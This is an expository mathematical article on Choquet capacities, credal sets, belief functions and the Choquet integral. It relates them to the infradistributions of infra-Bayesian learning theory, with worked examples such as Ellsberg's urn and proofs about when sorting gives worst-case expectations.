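# Choquet capacities, belief functions and Choquet integrals as special sets of probabilities and special infradistributions

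## Background: worst-case expectations and infradistributions

A Choquet capacity, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and a larger event never gets a smaller number, but the numbers of two separate events need not add up to the number of their union. Probabilities are the special case in which they always do add up. Statisticians and economists have long used capacities for uncertainty that no single probability distribution describes well. Many capacities, but not all, represent a set of probability distributions together with the rule of judging every gamble by its worst expected value over that set.

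Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infradistributions in 2020 as the basic objects of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses cannot include the true world. An infradistribution also generalises a set of probability distributions with its worst-case expectations. The two theories therefore overlap, and where they do, the older results about capacities also apply to infra-Bayesian agents. These results are useful in practice mostly for computation, because for some capacities a worst-case expectation can be computed with just a sort or a short sum.

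### Credal sets and the Ellsberg urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Bet I pays $100 if the ball is red, bet II if it is black, bet III if it is red or yellow, and bet IV if it is black or yellow. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred I to II and IV to III.

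No assignment of probabilities makes sense of both preferences. Preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than black. Preferring IV to III requires "black or yellow" to be more probable than "red or yellow", and once yellow cancels, black must be more probable than red. (Some later experiments found the pattern less common than people usually suppose, but the mathematics below does not depend on how common it is.)

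What a person does know about the urn is that the probabilities of red, black and yellow have the form (1/3, t, 2/3 − t), with t anywhere from 0 to 2/3. This is a *credal set*: a closed convex set of probability distributions. The term is the philosopher Isaac Levi's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests picturing such a set as a committee, each member of which holds one precise opinion. The *lower expectation* of a gamble f over a credal set K is the smallest expected value that any member gives it:

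h(f) = min { Σ p(x) f(x) : p in K }.

If the prize is 1 instead of $100, the bet on black has expected value t, which can be as low as 0, so h = 0. The bet on "black or yellow" has expected value t + (2/3 − t) = 2/3 whatever t is, so h = 2/3. The same calculation gives h = 1/3 for both red and "red or yellow" (the worst case for the latter is t = 2/3, when there are no yellow balls). A person who ranks bets by h therefore prefers I to II and IV to III, which is the observed pattern. Ellsberg's table lists the same minima for bets I to IV as 2, 0, 2 and 4, on a scale where $100 counts as 6.

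Lower expectations don't add up. Black alone is worth 0 and yellow alone is worth 0, yet the two together are worth 2/3, because the value of t that is worst for one colour is best for the other. There is also a formula for every gamble on this urn at once. The expected value of f is linear in t, so its minimum sits at one end of the range, and

h(f) = (1/3) f(red) + (2/3) min( f(black), f(yellow) ).

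The largest expected value of f over the set is −h(−f). For an event, this is the upper probability, which equals one minus the lower probability of the complement. For example, the upper probability of black is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

We can assume the set of distributions is closed and convex without losing generality. The expected value of f under a mixture of two distributions is a weighted average of its expected values under each, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Adding all mixtures to the set therefore does not change any lower expectation.

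Ellsberg thought that a person who looked only at the minimum expectation would throw away evidence. He proposed giving weight ρ to the expectation under a best-guess distribution and weight 1 − ρ to the minimum. This weighted average is itself a lower expectation over a smaller credal set, obtained by moving every member of the original set a fraction ρ of the way towards the best guess. For example, if the best guess is an even split and ρ = 1/4, the probability of black ranges from 1/12 to 7/12 instead of from 0 to 2/3. The bet on black is then worth 1/12, or 0.5 on Ellsberg's scale, which is the figure in his table. So a fair amount of the disagreement about how pessimistic to be is disagreement about how large the set should be.

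### Why infra-Bayesian theory wants such sets

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over a list of hypotheses, and the usual guarantees assume that the truth is on the list. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such assumptions are often unrealistic for an agent acting in the physical world, because any family of distributions that includes an exact description of that world would be far too large for the agent to handle.

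Their alternative lets a hypothesis be partial. A model assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over the agent's next observation. A household robot might have fairly exact probabilities for how a cup moves when pushed, but only a wide set of distributions for what the people in the room will do. The model is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set. That distribution may change from round to round in response to the agent's past behaviour, and several models can be true at once. The reward guaranteed by a true model is the best lower expectation available to an agent that knew the model. An agent with low regret, in Appel and Kosoy's sense, earns on average nearly that much or more for every true model in its class.

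An agent with this guarantee can have higher regret than a Bayesian agent whose prior is correct. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in a small simulation where agents choose between two arms of a slot machine. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm sometimes yields a reward of −1000. When 99% of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent's prior put only 1% on risk, that agent's median regret was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for an infra-Bayesian agent that put no prior on risk. When 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian prior was correct, median regret was 0.4 for the Bayesian agent and 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

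### Infradistributions in two forms

Credal sets are enough for a single decision. Infra-Bayesian theory uses a wider class, infradistributions, mainly because of learning. An update that keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans generally turns a credal set into an object that is not a credal set. Infradistributions have two equivalent definitions.

In the first, an infradistribution over a space X of outcomes is a functional h that assigns a real number to each bounded continuous function f on X and has five properties.

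- Monotonicity: if f ≤ f′ everywhere, then h(f) ≤ h(f′).
- Concavity: h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p h(f) + (1 − p) h(f′) for every p between 0 and 1.
- Normalisation: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for constant functions.
- Lipschitz continuity: for some constant, the difference between h(f) and h(f′) is never more than that constant times the largest gap between f and f′.
- Compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that, whenever f and f′ agree on C, h(f) and h(f′) differ by at most ε times the largest gap between f and f′.

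Concavity is the mathematical form of hedging. Half a bet on black plus half a bet on yellow is worth 1/3 in Ellsberg's urn, although each bet alone is worth nothing. The last property holds trivially when X is finite, since C can be all of X. It matters on infinite spaces, where it excludes, for example, the worst case over all natural numbers: no finite set of numbers accounts for nearly all of that functional's behaviour. (X itself can be any Polish space, meaning one with a countable dense subset whose topology comes from a complete metric. Finite sets and the real line both qualify.)

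The second definition uses sets. An *a-measure* is a pair (m, b) of a measure m on X, whose total mass need not be 1, and a number b ≥ 0. It gives f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f against m. An infradistribution is then a set H of a-measures that is convex and closed, that contains (m, b + c) whenever it contains (m, b) and c ≥ 0, and whose measures all lie within one compact set. Normalisation now means that some member of H has b = 0 and that the smallest value of total mass plus b in H is exactly 1. The bridge between the two forms is

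h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }.

We recover H from h by taking every a-measure with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for all f. This works by ordinary convex duality, because a concave function is the lower envelope of the affine functions above it, and a-measures are affine functions of f. Monotonicity rules out negative measures, and h(0) = 0 forces b ≥ 0.

We can write m as λμ, where λ ≥ 0 is a scale and μ is a probability distribution. Aryal and colleagues explain that, after an observation, b is the value of the branches that the observation has ruled out, and λ is the weight on the branches that are still possible.

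Most points in H are redundant, because raising b never lowers a minimum. The informative ones are the *minimal points*, whose b cannot be lowered without leaving H. The named types of infradistribution differ in what their minimal points look like.

| Type | Minimal points | Behaviour of h |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a h(f) for a ≥ 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 |
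| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c + f) = c + h(f) for every constant c |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a h(f) for every constant c and a ≥ 0 |
| Sharp | all probability distributions on a compact set C | h(f) = minimum of f over C |

Crisp infradistributions are the familiar case, in which the minimal points form a compact convex set of probability distributions and h is the lower expectation of that set. Any two of the first three properties together imply crispness, as shown in the middle column.

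A small example illustrates each of the three looser types. For a homogeneous example that isn't crisp, let λ range from 1 to 2 with b = 0. A sure gain of c is then worth c, while a sure loss counts double. For a cohomogeneous example, let λ range from 1/2 to 1 with b = 1 − λ. Any part of a sure amount above 1 then counts only half. For a C-additive example, return to the urn, take an even split of black and yellow as the reference point, and add to each expected value a compensation b equal to half the distance between t and 1/3. The bet on black is now worth 1/6. A bet with ten times the prize is also worth 1/6, because the worst case for both is t = 0, where the expected prize is 0 and the compensation is 1/6.

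Cohomogeneous infradistributions can also be described in terms of loss. Let L = 1 − f be the loss. With b = 1 − λ, the value λμ(f) + b equals 1 − λμ(L), so the worst case for reward corresponds to the largest value of λμ(L) over measures λμ of total mass at most 1. Recent infra-Bayesian texts start from loss and call such measures *contributions*.

Sharp infradistributions express complete ignorance within fixed limits. Ellsberg's paper also has an example of this, an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, where h(f) is the smaller of f(red) and f(black). The 90-ball urn is crisp but not sharp. However, its formula is a weighted sum of sharp infradistributions, with weight 1/3 on the one for the set {red} and 2/3 on the one for {black, yellow}. Sharp infradistributions combine in the same way to form one whole class of capacities.

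The members of that class are called *belief functions*, in the sense that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer gave the term. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018), which reviews the decision rules for them, uses the term in the same sense. The original infra-Bayesian sequence uses it differently, for maps that assign to each policy, complete or partial, a nonempty set of a-measures over the histories that may result. Such a map plays the role of an environment in ordinary reinforcement learning and takes a policy as its input, whereas a Dempster–Shafer belief function takes an event.

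The clash over the term "belief function" is fading. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa (the forum names of Appel and Kosoy), now describes the sequence's notation as obsolete and refers newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which calls the hypotheses "crisp causal laws". In discussions of capacities, "belief function" has its Dempster–Shafer meaning.

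### The cost of a worst case

The worst case for the urn was easy to find because its credal set is a line segment with two ends. Suppose instead that there are 20 outcomes and all we know is that none has probability above 1/10. The corners of this credal set are the distributions that spread their mass evenly over ten of the outcomes, and there are 184,756 of them. We could find the worst-case expectation of f by checking every corner, or more efficiently by solving a linear program, but the simplest method is to sort the 20 values of f and average the lowest ten.

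General convex sets lack this advantage, which limits the working implementations. Aryal and colleagues store an infradistribution as a list of its extremal minimal points, the analogue of corners. Their raw update adds no new points, but mixing hypotheses with prior weights can, because each choice of one point per hypothesis is a candidate. Ten hypotheses with two points each yield up to 1,024. Their program is limited to small hypothesis spaces, and scaling it up remains an open problem. Appel and Kosoy improve the known regret bounds for robust reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can get regret that grows only as the square root of the number of episodes.

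Worst-case expectations are easy to compute for the 20-outcome set because the worst-case probabilities of events, which form a capacity, determine the worst-case expectation of every f. For most credal sets, these probabilities are not enough to determine it. This raises the question of which classes of infradistribution have a similar shortcut, and whether they keep it when an agent updates on observations, combines its hypotheses, plans over several steps and tests one set of distributions against another.

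## Capacities and the sets of probabilities they define

Let X be a finite set of n outcomes. A *capacity* on X is a function v that assigns a number to every event, with v(∅) = 0, v(X) = 1, and v(A) ≤ v(B) whenever B contains A. On infinite spaces, the definition often includes a continuity condition. For example, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) requires v to be continuous along increasing and decreasing sequences of events, which is automatic on a finite space.

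The worst-case probabilities in Ellsberg's urn form a capacity. Red gets 1/3, black and yellow get 0 each, "black or yellow" gets 2/3, and the other two pairs of colours get 1/3 each.

The *conjugate* of v is the function v*(A) = 1 − v(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ is the complement of A. If v gives lower bounds on probabilities, v* gives the upper bounds that follow from them.

The *core* of v is the set of all probability distributions that respect the bounds:

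core(v) = { p : p(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A }.

For the urn, the bounds on red and on "black or yellow" add up to 1, so every p in the core gives red exactly 1/3. The other bounds don't restrict how black and yellow share the remaining 2/3. The core is therefore the credal set given by the urn's description. In general, the core is a polytope, because finitely many linear inequalities define it, but it may be empty.

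The term "core" comes from cooperative game theory. In that setting, the outcomes are players, v(A) is what the coalition A can earn on its own, and the core contains the ways of dividing the total that give no coalition a reason to leave. Many theorems about capacities are stated in this language. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* (Studený and Kroupa, 2014) gives a short dictionary, in which an "exact game" corresponds to a coherent lower probability and a "convex game" to a 2-monotone one.

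Choquet took the word "capacity" from electrostatics, where the Newtonian capacity of a body is the charge that a conductor of that shape holds at unit potential. *Theory of capacities* (Choquet, 1954) started from the question in potential theory of whether approximations from inside and from outside give the same Newtonian capacity for every Borel set (roughly, every set that can be built step by step from simple ones). They do, and the proof rests on the inequality f(A∪B) + f(A∩B) ≤ f(A) + f(B). Choquet found that this is the first of an infinite sequence of inequalities that Newtonian capacity satisfies. Upper probabilities can satisfy the same inequalities, and their conjugates then satisfy them with the signs reversed. The reversed inequalities define the most useful classes of lower probability.

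### From monotone to additive

Each class in the table contains all the classes below it. The last column gives a capacity that belongs to its row's class but not to the class in the next row.

| Class | Condition | Example that goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | v never decreases as events grow | Two points with 0.6 each |
| Non-empty core | Some p has p(A) ≥ v(A) for every A | Three points with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3; every pair 0.6 |
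| Coherent lower probability | v(A) is the minimum of p(A) over the core | Four points, from two distributions |
| 2-monotone | v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) | Three points with 0 each; every pair 1/2 |
| Infinitely monotone | Inclusion–exclusion inequality for any number of events | Ellsberg's urn |
| Additive | v(A∪B) = v(A) + v(B) for disjoint A and B | |

The first two examples are from a lecture, Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*. They are easiest to read as betting prices, where v(A) is the most someone will pay for a ticket that returns 1 if A happens. Suppose a person values each of two outcomes at 0.6, and exactly one of them must happen. That person will pay 1.2 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. No distribution is compatible with these prices, because its two probabilities would have to sum to at least 1.2.

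Requiring v(A∪B) ≥ v(A) + v(B) for disjoint events isn't enough to rule this out, as Destercke and Dubois (2014) point out in *Special Cases*. For instance, suppose v is 0 on each of three points and 0.7 on each pair. Then v satisfies the inequality, but tickets on all three pairs cost 2.1 in total and return 2 whatever happens.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) states in its game-theoretic form, gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the core to be non-empty. A collection of events is *balanced* if its members can be given positive weights such that, for every point, the weights of the events containing it add up to 1. The condition is that, for every balanced collection, the weighted sum of the values v(A) is at most 1. In the example, the three pairs are balanced with weight 1/2 each, and their weighted sum is 1.05, so the core is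 empty. The condition is necessary because any p in the core satisfies p(A) ≥ v(A) for every event A, and the weighted sum of the p(A) is 1. Its sufficiency follows from linear programming duality.

A capacity with a non-empty core can still have bounds that are too loose. In Miranda's three-point example, the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) satisfies all the bounds, but every distribution that satisfies them gives the first point more than its stated minimum of 0.1. If p(1) were 0.1, the lower bounds of 0.6 on {1, 2} and {1, 3} would force p(2) and p(3) to be at least 0.5 each, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The same problem appears with bets. Tickets on {1, 2} and {1, 3} together return 1 plus a ticket on point 1, so someone who will pay 1.2 for the two is committed to paying 0.2 for that ticket, whatever price they quote for it. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*,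 writes coherence as a family of inequalities of this kind, with some tickets on one side and copies of a single ticket on the other.

The repair, which Miranda calls the *natural extension*, replaces each v(A) by the minimum of p(A) over all p in the core. Here it raises v({1}) from 0.1 to 0.2 and changes no other value. The core stays the same, so we can replace any capacity that has a non-empty core by a coherent lower probability that defines the same set of probabilities.

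2-monotonicity is a stronger condition, and the prices above don't give it an obvious motivation. (Miranda lists this among its drawbacks.) An equivalent form is easier to picture: adding a point i to an event raises v at least as much when the event is already larger. That is, if S is part of T and i lies outside T, then

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

Oyama (2023) notes in *Cores of Convex Games* that we only need to check the cases where T has one more point than S. With 20 outcomes, this means checking about 50 million inequalities instead of about 550 billion pairs of events under the original definition.

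A simple way to produce 2-monotone capacities is to take a probability distribution P₀ and a convex function g from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and set v(A) = g(P₀(A)). The set of distributions on 20 outcomes that give no outcome a probability above 1/10 is of this type, with P₀ uniform and v(A) = max(0, 2P₀(A) − 1). For example, an event with 15 outcomes has a lower probability of 1/2, because the five outcomes outside it can have at most 1/10 each. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (Vu, Destercke and Pichon, 2026) lists other common families, including the capacities that come from separate lower and upper bounds on the probability of each outcome.

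For infinite monotonicity, the inequality must hold for every finite number of events. With three events it is

v(A∪B∪C) ≥ v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(A∩B) − v(A∩C) − v(B∩C) + v(A∩B∩C).

Probabilities satisfy this as an equality. The capacity on points 1, 2 and 3 that gives 0 to single points and 1/2 to pairs is 2-monotone, since the only case that needs checking is two overlapping pairs, where both sides equal 1. But it isn't infinitely monotone, because for the three pairs the left side of the longer inequality is 1 and the right side is 3/2. The infinitely monotone capacities are the belief functions of Dempster and Shafer, which can be built from non-negative weights on sets. The urn's capacity is a belief function because its formula is a weighted sum of this kind, but it isn't additive. For an additive v, the core is a single distribution and v equals its own conjugate.

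### One vertex for each ordering

The core of a 2-monotone capacity has a very regular shape. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, described it for convex games, and the journal version followed in 1971. The construction starts with the empty event and adds the outcomes one at a time, in some order x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Each outcome gets the amount by which v rises when it joins:

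p(x₁) = v({x₁}), p(x₂) = v({x₁, x₂}) − v({x₁}), and so on up to p(xₙ) = 1 − v({x₁, …, xₙ₋₁}).

These numbers are non-negative and add up to 1, so p is a probability distribution for any capacity v. If v is 2-monotone, p also belongs to the core. To prove this, we build an arbitrary event A from the empty set by adding its members in the same order. Each member joins only the earlier members of A, whereas in the construction of p it joined everything that came before it. By 2-monotonicity, v rose at least as much in the construction of p. Adding up the increases over the members of A gives p(A) ≥ v(A).

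Every p of this kind is a vertex of the core. It satisfies n of the core's constraints with equality, since p({x₁}) = v({x₁}), p({x₁, x₂}) = v({x₁, x₂}) and so on, and these n equations have only one solution.

There are no other vertices. Oyama gives a short proof, which goes as follows. Let p be a vertex, and call an event tight if p(A) = v(A). If A and B are tight, then

p(A) + p(B) = v(A) + v(B) ≤ v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≤ p(A∪B) + p(A∩B).

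The two ends are equal, so the union and the intersection are also tight. Now take a chain of tight events from ∅ to X that is as long as possible, and suppose that one of its steps adds two outcomes i and j together. If some tight event contained exactly one of them, we could use unions and intersections to fit another tight event into that step, and the chain would not have been the longest. So every tight event contains both i and j or neither, and we can move a little probability from i to j, or from j to i, and stay in the core. Then p is the midpoint of two other points of the core, so it can't be a vertex. Every step must therefore add exactly one outcome, and the chain gives an ordering that produces p.

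For the capacity that is 0 on single points and 1/2 on pairs, the order 1, 2, 3 gives p = (0, 1/2, 1/2), because adding point 1 leaves v at 0, adding point 2 raises it to 1/2, and adding point 3 raises it to 1. The order 1, 3, 2 gives the same distribution. Both orders that begin with point 2 give (1/2, 0, 1/2), and both that begin with point 3 give (1/2, 1/2, 0). The six orders therefore yield three vertices, and the core is the triangle they span, which consists of all distributions that give no point a probability above 1/2.

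There are at most n! vertices, and often far fewer, because different orderings can give the same distribution. Studený and Kroupa show that after duplicates are deleted, none of the remaining distributions is a mixture of the others. For the 20-outcome set, every ordering gives 0 to the first ten outcomes and 1/10 to each of the last ten, so the roughly 2.4 quintillion orderings produce only the 184,756 vertices counted before. Finding a worst case doesn't require listing them, because sorting the outcomes by the value of f gives the right ordering. The Choquet integral uses this fact.

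Conversely, if every ordering yields a member of the core, the capacity is 2-monotone. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) credits this converse to Ichiishi in 1981. To prove it, take events E and F and choose an ordering that starts with E∩F, then adds the rest of E, and then the rest of F. The resulting p agrees with v on E∩F, E and E∪F. Therefore p(F) = v(E∪F) + v(E∩F) − v(E), and since p is in the core, this is at least v(F).

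If v is a 2-monotone capacity, any two nested events have a common worst case, meaning one distribution in the core that gives both events their lowest probability. If A is part of B, an ordering that begins with A and continues with the rest of B gives such a distribution p, with p(A) = v(A) and p(B) = v(B). In particular, every event attains its bound, so v is coherent. Conversely, suppose that v is coherent and that any two nested events have a common worst case. If p is the common worst case for E∩F and E∪F, then v(E∪F) + v(E∩F) = p(E∪F) + p(E∩F) = p(E) + p(F) ≥ v(E) + v(F), so v is 2-monotone.

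### Where coherence is not enough

Let the four points be 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b. Let p be uniform on the first two and q uniform on the last two, and let v(A) be the smaller of p(A) and q(A). The capacity v is coherent because it gives each event its minimum probability over a set of distributions. It is 0 on single points and on the pairs {1a, 1b} and {2a, 2b}, and 1/2 on the other four pairs and all triples.

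The sets E = {1a, 2a} and F = {1a, 2b} each have value 1/2. Their union is a triple, with value 1/2, and their intersection is a single point, with value 0. 2-monotonicity would require 1/2 + 0 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2, which is false.

*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley 1999) illustrates the same structure with two tosses of a fair coin that have an unknown connection. The second toss might always match the first (1a is two heads and 1b is two tails) or always be its opposite (2a and 2b). E is heads on the first toss and F is heads on the second, and each has probability 1/2. "At least one head" is least likely if the tosses always match, and "two heads" is least likely if they never do. So no single probability distribution minimizes the probability of both events, even though "two heads" is contained in "at least one head".

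The core of v is nevertheless exactly the segment from p to q. Any distribution in the core gives the complementary events {1a, 2a} and {1b, 2b} probability at least 1/2 each, so it gives both exactly 1/2. The same goes for {1a, 2b} and {1b, 2a}. These four equations imply that 1a and 1b have equal probability, as do 2a and 2b, and the distributions with this property are exactly the mixtures of p and q. If p and q are two rival hypotheses, then v fully determines the set an agent gets by allowing for either.

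The shortcut through orderings fails. The order 1a, 2a, 2b, 1b gives probability 1/2 to 2a and 1/2 to 1b, which leaves F with probability 0 when it should have at least 1/2. Of the 24 orderings, eight give p, eight give q and eight give distributions outside the core. Together they produce the even split over each of the six pairs of points. These six distributions are the corners of an octahedron, and the core is one of its diagonals. Studený and Kroupa recall that the core always lies inside the convex hull of the distributions that come from orderings, but without 2-monotonicity the hull can be much larger than the core.

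A coherent lower probability can fail to be 2-monotone only if the space has at least four points. Coherence guarantees the 2-monotone inequality when E and F are disjoint, because the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima. It also guarantees the inequality when E∪F is the whole space, because some p in the core has p(E∩F) = v(E∩F), and then v(E) + v(F) ≤ p(E) + p(F) = 1 + v(E∩F). The inequality is trivial if one event contains the other. A failure therefore needs a point in both events, a point only in E, a point only in F and a point in neither. Adding points of probability zero to the four-point example gives a failure for any larger number of points.

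Quaeghebeur and de Cooman (2008), in *Extreme lower probabilities*, computed how quickly the coherent and 2-monotone classes diverge as the space grows. On a given space, each class is a convex set whose members are all mixtures of its extreme members. On three points there are eight extreme coherent lower probabilities. Seven are infinitely monotone, and the eighth is the capacity with 0 on points and 1/2 on pairs. On four points there are 402 extreme coherent lower probabilities but only 41 extreme 2-monotone ones. On five points the 2-monotone class has 117,983, and the search for coherent ones had found 1,743,093 when a hardware failure ended it. These counts measure how complicated the classes are, not how often each kind occurs in practice.

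Specialists seem to disagree about how common 2-monotonicity is in practice. Walley writes that most coherent lower probabilities met in applications are not 2-monotone, while Miranda says in a lecture that almost all models in the literature are. They are probably counting different things. The named families in the literature are mostly 2-monotone, and people choose them partly because they are easy to compute with. Walley has in mind sets defined by the constraints of a particular problem, such as "this event is at least as probable as that one", and expects 2-monotonicity to become rarer as the space grows. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian theory can be any suitable convex set, so there is no general reason to expect it to be 2-monotone.

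Even a 2-monotone capacity can lose information about the set of probabilities it came from. Walley's example is a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. Someone judges that a win has probability at most 1/2, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. Writing the probabilities of a win, draw and loss in that order, the distributions that satisfy these judgments form a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The minimum probabilities of events over this triangle are 2-monotone, as they always are when there are only three outcomes. But their core is a larger set with five vertices, one of which is (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), where a draw is more probable than a win. The lower expectation of a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw is 0 over the triangle and −1/6 over the core.

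## The Choquet integral: worst cases by sorting

A capacity puts values on events, but an agent usually has to value gambles with many possible payoffs. The Choquet integral extends a capacity v from events to gambles by cutting each gamble f into layers. Whatever happens, f pays at least min f. Above that level, a thin layer of payoff at height t works like a small ticket on the event {f ≥ t}, the set of outcomes where f pays at least t. Pricing every such ticket with v and adding up the prices gives

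Ch(f) = min f + ∫ v({f ≥ t}) dt, where t runs from min f to max f.

If v is a probability distribution, this is the ordinary expected value. The formula is defined for any capacity, even one with an empty core, so the result need not be a worst case.

### One sort and n lookups

On a finite space, the event {f ≥ t} changes only when t passes one of the payoffs, so the integral is a short sum:

1. Sort the outcomes from the highest payoff to the lowest, as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.
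2. Look up v on the nested events S₁ = {x₁}, S₂ = {x₁, x₂}, and so on.
3. Give each outcome xᵢ the weight v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁), where S₀ is the empty event.
4. Multiply each payoff by its weight and add up.

If two outcomes have the same payoff, their order doesn't matter, because their combined weight is the same either way.

Suppose v is the three-point capacity with value 0 on single points and 1/2 on pairs, and f = (0, 1, 3). Sorted from the highest value of f to the lowest, the points are 3, 2, 1, and v is 0, 1/2 and 1 on the nested events {3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Point 3 therefore gets weight 0, and points 2 and 1 get 1/2 each, so Ch(f) = 3·0 + 1·1/2 + 0·1/2 = 1/2. The layer of f between 0 and 1 is one ticket on {2, 3}, worth 1/2, and the layer between 1 and 3 is two tickets on {3}, worth 0.

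The weights (1/2, 1/2, 0) are one of the three vertices of the core. The other two vertices give f expected values of 3/2 and 2, so 1/2 is the worst case. Integrating f against the conjugate, which is 1/2 on single points and 1 on pairs, gives 1 + 2·1/2 = 2, the best case.

One evaluation takes about n log n comparisons to sort the outcomes and n − 1 lookups of v, since v(X) = 1 is already known. With 20 outcomes, it takes 19 lookups, whereas a linear program over the core starts with more than a million constraints, one per event. The lookups are fast if v has a formula, as it does when no outcome can have probability above 1/10. In that case, the last ten outcomes in the sorted order get weight 1/10 each, which is why averaging the ten lowest payoffs worked.

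### When the sorted value is the worst case

Let v be a coherent lower probability. Then Ch(f) is at most the lower expectation of f over the core, and the two are equal for every f exactly when v is 2-monotone.

For any p in the core, the expected value of f is min f + ∫ p({f ≥ t}) dt, and p({f ≥ t}) ≥ v({f ≥ t}) for every t. So the expected value is at least Ch(f).

Equality requires a single p in the core that matches v on all the events {f ≥ t}. Coherence guarantees a matching p in the core for each event, but the p may differ between events. If v is 2-monotone, the weights from step 3 give one p that works for all of them. By construction, p(Sᵢ) = v(Sᵢ) for every i, and by Shapley's argument, the distribution built from any ordering is in the core. The expected value of f under this p is Ch(f), so the bound is attained.

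Now suppose that equality holds for every f, and take any events E and F. The gamble f = 1_E + 1_F pays at least 1 on E∪F and 2 on E∩F, so its Choquet integral is v(E∪F) + v(E∩F). Its lower expectation is at least v(E) + v(F), because the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima. These are equal by assumption, so v(E∪F) + v(E∩F) ≥ v(E) + v(F), which means that v is 2-monotone.

A lower probability is 2-monotone if and only if, for every chain of nested events, a single distribution in its credal set gives every event in the chain its lowest probability. *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) states this key step as a lemma and credits it to Chateauneuf and Jaffray (1989).

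The four-point example shows what goes wrong otherwise. In its coin-toss version, f = 1_E + 1_F is the number of heads in two tosses that either always match or always differ. The expected number of heads is 1 under both hypotheses and every mixture of them, so the lower expectation is 1. But the Choquet integral adds the lowest probability of at least one head, 1/2, to the lowest probability of two heads, 0, which gives 1/2. This is below the lower expectation because no distribution in the core attains both minima.

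The error is always on the cautious side, but it can still lead to bad choices. An agent that used the Choquet integral here would choose a sure 0.9 over a payoff equal to the number of heads, even though the expected number of heads is 1 under every distribution it considers possible.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* states the inequality, with equality in the 2-monotone case, for a lower probability and a credal set associated with it. Equality also requires that set to be the whole core. The following example is essentially one from *n-Monotone lower previsions*, by de Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda. Suppose there are three outcomes a, b and c, and we know only that c is at least as probable as a. The lower probability of {b, c} is 1/2, and that of every other event except the whole space is 0. This capacity is 2-monotone. The gamble that pays 0, 1 and 2 on a, b and c has expected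 value 1 + p(c) − p(a), which is never below 1, yet its Choquet integral is 1/2. As in Walley's football example, the core is larger than the original set, since it also contains (1/2, 1/2, 0), where a is more probable than c.

### Gambles that don't hedge each other

Two gambles f and g are *comonotone* if there is no pair of outcomes where f pays more on the first and g pays more on the second. Tickets on nested events are comonotone, and a constant is comonotone with everything. For comonotone gambles, Ch(f + g) = Ch(f) + Ch(g), because a single ordering of the outcomes sorts f, g and f + g, so step 3 produces the same weights for all three.

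On the three-point capacity, f = (0, 1, 3) and g = (0, 2, 2) are comonotone. Their Choquet integrals are 1/2 and 1, and the integral of their sum (0, 3, 5) is 3/2. The gamble h = (3, 1, 0) ranks the outcomes in the opposite order to f. Its integral is 1/2, but the integral of f + h = (3, 2, 3) is 5/2, while the separate integrals of f and h add up to only 1. An agent that values gambles by the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity gains from combining them only when they hedge each other.

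Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, proved that this property characterises the integral. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) states the theorem compactly: a functional I is the Choquet integral of some capacity if and only if it is monotone, adds up over comonotone gambles, and has I(1) = 1. We have just seen one direction. The other has a short proof when X is finite. Set v(A) = I(1_A), and write f as the constant min f plus, for each Sᵢ, a ticket on Sᵢ multiplied by the gap between the payoffs of xᵢ and xᵢ₊₁. All these pieces are comonotone, so I(f) is the sum of their values. A ticket is comonotone with itself, so two tickets on A are worth 2v(A). The same reasoning covers all positive rational multiples, and monotonicity extends it to real ones. Summing the values gives the layer formula. *Note on comonotonic additivity* characterises comonotone additivity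 more generally, as additivity on chains of sets.

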